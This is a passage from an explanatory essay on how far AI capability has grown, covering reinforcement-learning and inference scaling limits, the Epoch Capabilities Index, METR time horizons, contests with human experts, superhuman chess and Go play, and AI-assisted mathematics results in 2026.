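This is strong evidence that a particular model, trained on particular problems with a particular method, stops improving. It is weaker evidence about RL in general, because the ceiling can change. Doing the last step of the model's arithmetic more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, so a good part of the apparent limit came from a numerical mismatch between two pieces of software. Larger models help too. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated with these results, reports that a much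 larger model overtook the small one with a sixth of the RL compute. The ceiling can also be hard to locate, as in the experiments described in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which were too short to determine it.

Researchers also disagree about whether RL teaches a model new ways of reasoning or only makes it choose its better ideas more often. If it only improves the choice, no amount of RL compute can take a model past what its pretraining made possible. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. After RL on mathematics, models usually solved more problems at the first attempt, but often fewer within 1,024 attempts than before. On those tests, RL had made the models more reliable but narrower. But on a puzzle called BoxNet, which one model rarely solved before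 RL, training raised its success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% at the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

Cheng and colleagues also sorted the solutions by strategy. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but about one solution in eight used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. The original model might have found some of these with more attempts, so the experiment doesn't settle the dispute, though it is evidence against the simplest version of each side's case.

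### Longer thinking

Developers can also spend compute when a model is in use, by letting it write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. When OpenAI announced o1, its first model of this kind, in 2024, it published two charts of scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the charts show that a hundred times as much reasoning raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times as much RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

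Each tenfold increase in thinking therefore added about 30 points, and each tenfold increase in RL added 16 or 17. Ord concluded in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL typically needs 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from a hundred times as much thinking. He argued that RL had produced impressive gains because developers started from a very low base, and that further increases of that size would soon be impractical. DeepSeek's R1-Zero supports his point about the low base. According to Khatri and colleagues, its RL took less than 4% as much compute as its pretraining, so RL could grow about 27-fold, far less than 10,000-fold, before the two were equal.

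Epoch AI considers the 10,000 figure shaky. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis, the charts contain only a few points, and RL methods have probably improved a lot since. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as an older standard method.

Neither line can continue for long. At 30 points for each factor of ten, a billionfold increase would add 270 points on a test with a maximum score of 100. Some models stop improving well before they reach that maximum. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open models with 32 billion parameters on 60 AIME problems, with limits of 500 to 16,000 thinking tokens. Accuracy peaked at around 12,000 tokens and then fell.

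*Parcae* (2026) found a similar limit in an experimental design that thinks by passing text through the same layers again and again. Its loss approaches a floor exponentially:

L = L∞ + Z × e^(−zT)

T is the number of passes, and L∞, Z and z are fitted constants. The exponential makes the gains shrink much faster than a power law would. The gains levelled off at about the number of passes used in training, so training seems to limit how much a model can benefit from thinking for longer. This fits Ord and Epoch AI's shared view that RL helps largely by teaching models to make good use of longer answers.

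These limits apply to fairly small models. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o4-mini generated a total of about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It is an open question how far the largest models can go before more thinking stops helping.

### The dispute over diminishing returns

Toby Ord makes the case against scaling in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He defines accuracy as one divided by loss. Under Kaplan's law, accuracy grows as compute to the power 0.050, so compute has to grow as the twentieth power of accuracy. Doubling accuracy therefore takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. Ord told 80,000 Hours in an interview that developers have managed one such doubling, and that needing two more would probably be "game over". A billionfold increase in compute would yield about one and a half doublings.

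Computer scientists rarely consider a problem practical if the compute it requires grows as anything like the twentieth power. When a score rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, as o1's did, the compute required grows exponentially with the score, which is worse still and typical of brute force. Ord adds that better algorithms lower the whole curve of required compute without making it less steep. The transformer is an exception, and probably an important one, because Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage grows with scale.

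The twentieth power depends on measuring loss from zero, though, which no model can reach. Measuring from the lowest achievable loss instead gives an exponent of about 6.5 with Hoffmann's formula and 5.6 with the refit. Halving the reducible loss then takes about 50 to 90 times as much compute, rather than a million times. Ord notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, so each step was enough to remove about half of the reducible loss. Returns diminish much more slowly than the twentieth power suggests, but they still diminish, because each halving multiplies the compute needed by the same factor and removes only half as much loss as the one before.

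Ord accepts that returns in the real world may be much better than returns measured by loss. If a somewhat better model can do a job that the previous one could not, revenue may grow faster than the cost of training, and he thinks a system able to replace more than half of all human labour could justify an enormous bill. He also sees hope in the inefficiency of present methods, because people learn from far less data, so a better method must be possible. Whoever finds one could run it on data centres built for the present methods.

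Pilz and colleagues point out that more scaling isn't always useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so further progress on that task is worth very little. But where AI systems compete directly, as in financial trading, a small lead can bring a very large reward. The value of a given drop in loss therefore depends on the task.

The other main reply is that the price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls quickly, by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year according to Epoch AI's estimate. Eight months after o4-mini, GPT-5.2 reached the same FrontierMath score with about 5 million tokens, at about a third of the cost. A task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it might cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI adds that small, cheap models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use, so the actual decline may be slower.

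This is a good answer to the worry that advanced AI will stay too expensive to use. It only partly answers Ord, because making an existing ability cheaper to use doesn't create a new one.

Improving how models are used can also help more than scale. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, projected how often AI-written programs would pass their tests as training budgets grew. The projected pass rate rose from about 65% at $10 million to 75% at $100 million, 80% at $1 billion and 90% at $1 trillion, so spending 100,000 times as much would cut the failure rate from about 35% to 10%. The record at the time was already above those figures, because people had found better ways to use existing models.

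Genewein and colleagues leave open the overall relationship between effective compute and capability. At one extreme, each equal gain in capability takes ten times as much effective compute, so a billionfold increase yields nine such gains. At the other, capability grows in proportion to compute and becomes a billion times greater. Scores on fixed tests look much more like the first case, at least until they level off. Showing the second would require a measure of capability with no maximum and a true zero, and a demonstration that it grows in proportion to compute, but none of the scaling laws provides either.

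## What tests show about the growth of AI capability

The best models keep reaching the maximum score on benchmarks, but two broader measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon, have no maximum, and both have risen fast. The time horizon is a length of time, so a billionfold increase in it has a definite meaning, though a much narrower one than "a billion times smarter".

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

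Examiners sometimes have to compare students who sat different papers, and Epoch AI adapted their method to AI models. The formula is

score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

and its parts are these:

- C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which says how quickly scores rise as models improve.
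- σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

For example, ARC-AGI (a set of visual puzzles) and WeirdML (a set of machine-learning problems) both have a difficulty of 145.4. But ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML.

A program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the scores. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the easier test, while model B scores 80% on it and 50% on the harder one. Model A's capability must then equal the easier test's difficulty, model B's capability must be about 14 points higher, and the harder test's difficulty must equal model B's capability. Model A would therefore score 20% on the harder test, which it never took. With hundreds of scores,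 no set of values fits them all exactly, so Epoch AI calculates a range of plausible values for each model and publishes the average.

Epoch AI sets the units last, stretching and shifting the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. Before that, the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year.

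ECI scores, like Elo ratings, have no true zero, so the ratio of two scores doesn't measure how many times more capable one model is than another. Fable 5.2 scores 174 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, a ratio of 1.34. Subtracting 100 from every capability and difficulty would change no prediction, but the two models would then score 74 and 30, a ratio of about 2.5. Epoch AI describes the scale as arbitrary and single values as meaningless without others to compare them with.

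The 44-point gap represents a different amount of improvement on each test. The formula predicts a rise from about 4% to 99.8% on ARC-AGI and from 23% to 91% on WeirdML. The ratio of marks won to marks lost would therefore improve 10,000-fold on ARC-AGI and 34-fold on WeirdML. At 14 points a year, a billionfold improvement in this ratio would take about 7 years on ARC-AGI and 18 or 19 on WeirdML, though no test is long enough to confirm an improvement that large.

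The index also has the faults of its benchmarks. Developers can inflate a model's scores by training it to do well on popular tests, and a model that excels in one specialty can get a low ECI.

Growth rates differ between companies too. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026). The technology writer Ramez Naam cautions in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of the speed-up in Anthropic's public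 scores came from catching up with its rivals.

### People on the same scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, tried to place people on the scale by treating groups of people as extra models. It added published human scores on the benchmarks to the data behind an earlier version of the index, which used different units.

| Group | Estimated capability | When the best models reached it |
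|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | not yet (GPT-5 scored 2.81) |
| Top performer | 4.53 | forecast for October 2027 |

The estimates are weak, but if the forecast is right, AI will have gone from the level of an average person to the level of the best in about five years. The range of human ability would then be a fairly short stretch of the scale, with no sign that its upper end is special.

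When the lab used all 38 benchmarks, average people scored higher than experts. Researchers mostly test ordinary volunteers on common-sense puzzles, which are easy for people but have been hard for AI models, and test experts on difficult science questions. Because the lab estimates difficulty mainly from how models perform, the volunteers got a lot of credit for answering questions that people find easy. The lab removed eight benchmarks so that experts would rank above average people, which makes the scale more sensible but limits it to technical and scientific questions.

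Most groups also had only two to four scores. On one mathematics test, one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad represented top performers, and one doctoral student in computer science represented skilled generalists. Results varied even when more people were tested. Two groups of experts scored 81% and 70% on the same set of graduate-level science questions.

At the end of August 2026 the lab replaced the single ability with four. Each benchmark draws on the four in its own proportions, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The results were much less uniform:

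- In scientific knowledge and reasoning, the best models were probably ahead of every human group. On one chemistry test the best model scored 81% and experts 43%. Such tests reward broad recall, which is only part of doing science.
- In long practical tasks, such as repairing software, the best models had just reached the skilled generalists. The trend would take them past committees of experts by mid-2027.
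- In abstract puzzles, they were probably ahead of average people but behind experts, whom they would reach in spring 2027. They would pass the top performers in mid-2028.
- In older question-and-answer tests, people were ahead, but only because nobody had given those tests to recent models.

Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, so the data could support several answers. To get a stable answer, the lab had to assume that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. Even so, four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those runs, AI was still behind the average person on puzzles and about to overtake all experts on long tasks.

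### How long a task a model can do

Hours are easier to picture than index points. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it measures models by the time that people need for the same work:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
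2. An AI agent (a model with tools and the ability to take many steps) attempts each task six times, and a program checks the results.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which shows how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises.
4. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the time horizon.

The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. When agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

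A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has even odds of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's original set of tasks. It always succeeded at a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Multiple of GPT-2's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | 1 |
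| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | 4.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | 18 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes | about 100 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3.5 hours | 6,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 22,000 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | at least 29,000 |

(The first three figures come from the original tasks, and the rest from a larger set that METR introduced in January 2026.)

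That is nearly 15 doublings in a little over seven years, or one every six months. The pace has increased. With the larger set, METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

These figures depend on the choice of tasks. Changing the task set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, which made progress since 2023 look noticeably faster. Independent estimates from WeirdML had a doubling time of five months, close to METR's figures, but horizons almost four times as long. The growth rate therefore seems more reliable than the length of the horizons.

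Horizons are also much shorter when the required success rate is higher. At an 80% success rate, GPT-4's horizon was 37 seconds, and Naam reads METR's chart as showing about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Why the readings stop at 16 hours

METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To find where a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and it has few of those left. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on five of those 31 and estimated how long the others take.

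Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software-engineering tasks at least some of the time. Because there were so few failures, the 95% range for its time horizon was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best models would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By the time Opus 4.6 came out weeks later, Cotra had raised that guess to more than 100 hours.

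METR published new measurements in November, using much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled their report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the rest of the title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that progress is weaker where a program can't check the answer.

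### A 63-year task

A billion times GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds is about 63 years of continuous time, or roughly 280 working years of 2,000 hours each. A billion is about 30 doublings, which take ten years at four months each. Models had made nearly half of those doublings by April 2026. At the same pace, the remaining 15 or so would take another five years, until 2031.

No one could time a person on such a task, and there may be hardly any tasks of that kind. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully split a one-hour job like finding a bug, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A month-long project is easier to divide, and one that takes years of work nearly always consists of smaller pieces. A mathematician's year of work on a single conjecture may be a true year-long task, but most large software projects look more like collections of jobs that take a few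 weeks each.

If large software projects can be divided into smaller tasks, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to do almost any software project, with some copies planning the work and others carrying it out. Its measured time horizon would rise sharply even though its skill at each task had barely changed. Cotra expects this to work only in part, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, which would grow much more slowly than the time for one person.

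Ord writes that an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system could do the kinds of task in the benchmark with perfect reliability, however long they were. That system might still be unable to keep learning from experience or to think creatively, and another system might solve much harder problems of the same kind using less compute.

A simple model shows how improved reliability can produce such large numbers. Suppose an agent has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. An agent with a 16-hour horizon gets through each hour safely 95.8% of the time. Raising that to 97.9% doubles its horizon to 32 hours. At 99.9999%, its horizon is close to 80 years of uninterrupted work, or about 1.2 billion times GPT-2's. The agent in this example becomes far more useful for long projects without learning to do anything new. Real progress since GPT-2 has also included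 many new skills, so growth in the horizon reflects both those skills and better reliability.

### A contest with experts

A more direct approach is to give people and models the same problem and resources. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did this in *TasteVal* for one part of AI research, choosing and interpreting experiments. They built eight open-ended problems, such as selecting training data or modelling human preferences, and recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

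Neither the experts nor the models wrote any code. They described each experiment to the same AI programmer, which ran it on a single H100 chip and reported back. Every attempt could use up to 40 hours of the chip's time. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared each model with the best expert attempt on each problem:

compute multiplier = expert's chip time ÷ model's chip time, to reach the same score

The multiplier is 2 if an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

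Since December 2025 the best models have become much quicker at getting good results, with their multiplier doubling every three months, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, both before and after that date. Quality is measured as the model's improvement over a deliberately weak solution, divided by the expert's improvement.

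The multiplier cannot reach a billion on these problems, though doubling every three months would take it there in under eight years. The model would have to match the expert's 40 hours of work in 0.14 milliseconds of chip time, which is too short to train anything. The multiplier stops growing once a single quick experiment is enough to match the expert.

The experts still did some things better. The strongest first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature, but the experts' submissions contained none either. The problems may not have required one, so this result doesn't show that models can't invent.

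The design favoured models by giving every problem a fast, clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four of the problems, an earlier model's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. This exaggerates the handicap, because the experts could see their scores, and four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. But research seldom provides such a clear score, and none of the eight problems required choosing what to work on.

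### Benchmarks and real work

Companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at their employees' ordinary tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. So in October, OpenAI's agents still failed at most of these tasks, half a year after Claude Mythos Preview had passed 16 hours on METR's tasks.

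Agents' success rates varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

Naam argues that figures like these discredit forecasts based on benchmarks. After allowing for impossible requests and faulty tools, he estimates the 80% time horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates converted from ECI scores into METR's hours are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

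Much of that gap may arise because METR times testers who, like new contractors, don't know the project. Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. That would leave a factor of three or four to be explained by the unclear goals, other people and results no program can check that real work involves. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

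A constant gap would soon stop mattering. Even a factor of 41 is between five and six doublings, or less than two years at four months each. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI has risen far more slowly than the forecasts. A rough calculation from OpenAI's four percentages suggests why. If 2.8 and 5.7 hours are typical lengths for the two groups of tasks, an S-shaped curve like METR's gives these horizons:

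| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

By this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely moved. OpenAI's agents started to succeed at many longer tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Two points are too few to fit a curve reliably, and employees may have given the agents harder work as they improved, which would hide some of the progress. Still, both sides could be right about different things. Success on longer tasks helps people who can check the agents' work and discard failures, but people who want to stop supervising need the agents to be more dependable.

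In early 2025, the best models had horizons of one or two hours, but in experiments AI tools slowed experienced open-source programmers down, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Newer models sped them up, but METR could no longer tell by how much, because some developers refused to take part, or held back particular tasks, to avoid working without AI.

METR's later *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compares two models instead. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released four months after Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot with a single, easily measured task.

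In METR's November tests, models did much worse on tasks that depend on judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason, according to Newsroom America, is that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check each answer, but is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction.

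## How far machines have passed the best humans in games and mathematics

A chess game has a clear result, and a computer can check every step of a formal proof. People can therefore verify performances in games and mathematics that no human could match, which makes it easier to measure how far machines have surpassed human ability.

### Chess

Magnus Carlsen reached the highest rating of any human chess player, 2,882, in 2014. By 2024 the best chess engine had a rating of 3,643. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) calculated in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that this 761-point gap would give the engine a score of 98.8% against Carlsen at his peak, or odds of about 80 to 1. Odds of a billion to one would take a gap of 3,600 points, and Carlsen would then draw one game in 500 million and lose the rest.

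The figure of 80 to 1 is rough because Carlsen's rating comes from games against people, while the engine's comes from games against other engines. Adding 200 points to every engine's rating would be equally valid, but would raise the odds against Carlsen to 250 to 1. Subtracting 200 would cut them to 25 to 1. Only a long series of serious games between engines and top players could measure the gap, and few grandmasters have wanted to play one since engines began to win nearly every time.

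Draws also hold ratings down. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, its program AlphaZero beat the engine Stockfish with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws. AlphaZero won about 26 times as often as it lost, but because a draw counts as half a win, its rating lead was only about 52 points. Draws become more common as play improves. In the world championship finals of correspondence chess, where players may consult engines, almost every game is now a draw. Organisers of engine tournaments start games from unbalanced positions to reduce the number of draws.

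Most experts believe that two perfect chess players would always draw. If so, there may be little room above the best engines. An engine that drew nine games in ten against a perfect player and lost the other would be only 35 rating points behind. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess ratings, has put perfect play at roughly 3,600 on the human scale, which would give a perfect player odds of about 60 to 1 against Carlsen. Even a rating of 4,500 would mean only 11,000 to 1. The gap between the best human play and the best possible play is large enough for a machine to win nearly every game, but far too small for a billionfold advantage.

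### Go

Go players even out a difference in strength by letting the weaker player start with extra stones on the board. In January 2018 the Chinese program Fine Art beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, even though he had two extra stones. By most estimates, the best programs are two or three stones stronger than top professionals.

Before AI, Go professionals used to say that they would need a handicap of three or four stones against a perfect player. If they were right, programs are already at least halfway from the best human play to perfect play. But the professionals were guessing, since they had never seen better play than their own, and programs have since overturned many of their beliefs about good opening moves.

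A lead of two or three stones looks much larger when expressed as odds of winning. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go, 1,446 Elo points above the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. That gap implies odds of about 4,000 to 1 against the older program. Go's scoring rules usually rule out draws, so the odds can keep growing for longer than in chess.

These ratings describe games against ordinary opponents, and superhuman Go programs have lost badly to unusual ones. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program only to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by playing it against a fixed copy. In its most effective strategy, the attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounds it. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save. The attacker won more than 97% of its games, even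 when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

The attacking program otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs. An Elo rating can't represent this, because it assumes that a player who beats the champion will also beat anyone the champion beats. Researchers later retrained KataGo against the attack and tried a different network design. Some of these defences stopped the known strategies, but none stopped newly trained attackers. So a program can be far better than people on average and still have serious weaknesses that people can exploit.

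### From beginner to champion

AI Impacts, the research group that examined Kurzweil's forecast, also measured how long machines took to progress from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best players. This took about 50 years in chess, 40 in draughts, more than 30 in Go and 20 in the video game StarCraft. That is slower than some writers expect, because they picture the range of human ability as a tiny part of the whole scale, which machines should cross almost at once.

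A rough calculation for chess suggests that nothing special happened at the champion's level. A beginner's rating is around 900, so the human range covers about 2,000 points, and programs crossed it at about 40 points a year. They finished in the mid-2000s and have since gained ground at a similar rate. (The second half of this comparison has the same problem with rating pools.)

The time machines take to cross the range of human skill at a game depends on whether one counts years of research or hours of training. Years of research depend on how many people work on the game and how fast computers improve. Go took decades of research, but once DeepMind had the right method, AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and, after 36 hours of training, surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol.

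Language models crossed the range of human ability faster in mathematics than programs did in any of these games. At the end of 2024 they could solve the hardest problems in a contest for gifted school students. In February 2026 the First Proof challenge gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions with AI. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) compared this to finishing graduate school. A stricter round in June used expert graders and allowed no human help. According to Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*, none of the four systems matched a top mathematician, though the organisers could not include some of the strongest models. Five months later, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

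### Two Millennium problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven problems. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers and forecasters use to model fluid flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that a smooth fluid flow can break down. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth external force acts on it, and its total energy stays finite. It forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches, shrinking as it speeds up. The hard part was making the fluid's own motion cause the breakdown. An infinite force would trivially cause a breakdown, so the growing terms in the equations have to cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth.

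About 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model, found the Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours. Another model then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens while working on the problem, roughly as many words as a person could speak in 5,000 working years. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that all the agents' work, including failed attempts at other problems, would have cost $15 million at public prices for GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share of that is about $6.5 million.

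The Riemann hypothesis is that the zeta function, a formula closely tied to the prime numbers, equals zero only on a single line, apart from a simple, well-understood set of points. If this is true, the standard estimate of how many primes there are below a number X is never off by much more than √X. In October, an OpenAI model proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, that the zeros outside that set are all at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie.

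Levent Alpöge worked on the full Riemann hypothesis for about six weeks with an internal version of Claude, and released the proof on 20 November. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Two groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks. The method also proves a generalised version of the hypothesis. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a Navier–Stokes result stronger than OpenAI's.

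Few people expected this so soon. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis only 35 days before one appeared. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

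It is harder to say how far ahead of people this puts the machines. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, more than 900 pages long, without AI. It has gaps and is far from ready, but if it turns out to be right, Claude will have been ahead on this problem by months or years. Richard Borcherds, a Fields medalist, says that AI is already better than him at almost everything he does, according to Mint's *Is a proof enough if it isn't beautiful?*. Mathematicians have no Elo ratings that could turn such judgments into a ratio.

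### Algorithms that no one can beat

Some new results set limits on what any intelligence can do. One concerns the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. The standard fast method takes about n × log₂ n steps for a signal with n samples. In November, an OpenAI model found a method that takes about n × √(log₂ n) steps and proved that no method can do better in the standard mathematical model of these calculations, as Andreas Maier explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026).

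For a signal with a billion samples, log₂ n is about 30, so the new method saves a factor of about √30, or 5.5, ignoring fixed overheads that could cancel the gain on a real computer. A billionfold saving would need a signal so long that the number of samples would have 300 quadrillion digits. Future machines, however intelligent, can't improve on the new method by more than a constant factor within the same model of computation.

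Matrix multiplication, the main calculation in modern AI, has a similar limit. The textbook method for multiplying two n × n grids of numbers takes about n³ steps. OpenAI's algorithms bring the exponent as close to 2.25 as one likes. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* describes a second proof that the exponent can go no lower. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims an exponent of 2, which contradicts that proof. When n is 10,000, an exponent of 2.25 gives a billion steps, compared with a trillion for the textbook method and about three billion for the best exponent people had found. At that size, the improvement on the human record is only threefold, again ignoring overheads.

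Other barriers turned out to be lower than experts believed. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the work needed to solve certain logical puzzles multiplies by at least some fixed factor with each added variable. Researchers had based hundreds of papers on it. In October, an OpenAI model proved it false, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. Bengio's "exponential wall", one of his reasons to doubt that AI could become wildly more intelligent than people, is therefore a weaker obstacle for these puzzles than it seemed in 2022. But large puzzles can still be impossible to solve even if the work grows more slowly than exponentially.

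### Problems that remain

According to a Yam News report on all seven Millennium problems, four remained at least partly open in late November: P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and half of a problem about the Yang–Mills theory in physics. OpenAI's agents tried every open Millennium problem in September, but the company moved them to Navier–Stokes when that looked most promising. The agents spent only a few days on the others, so their failure is weak evidence that they can't solve them. OpenAI has since published partial results on the Hodge and Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjectures.

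Progress on elliptic curves looks more gradual. These are equations of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B, and mathematicians look for solutions in which x and y are both fractions. A curve's rank is the number of independent solutions it takes to generate all the others, apart from a limited set of exceptions. High ranks are rare, and raising the record from 28 to 29 took more than 18 years. Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* reports that Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell then used Claude, with a fairly simple prompt, to find curves of rank at least 30 and at least 31 within days.

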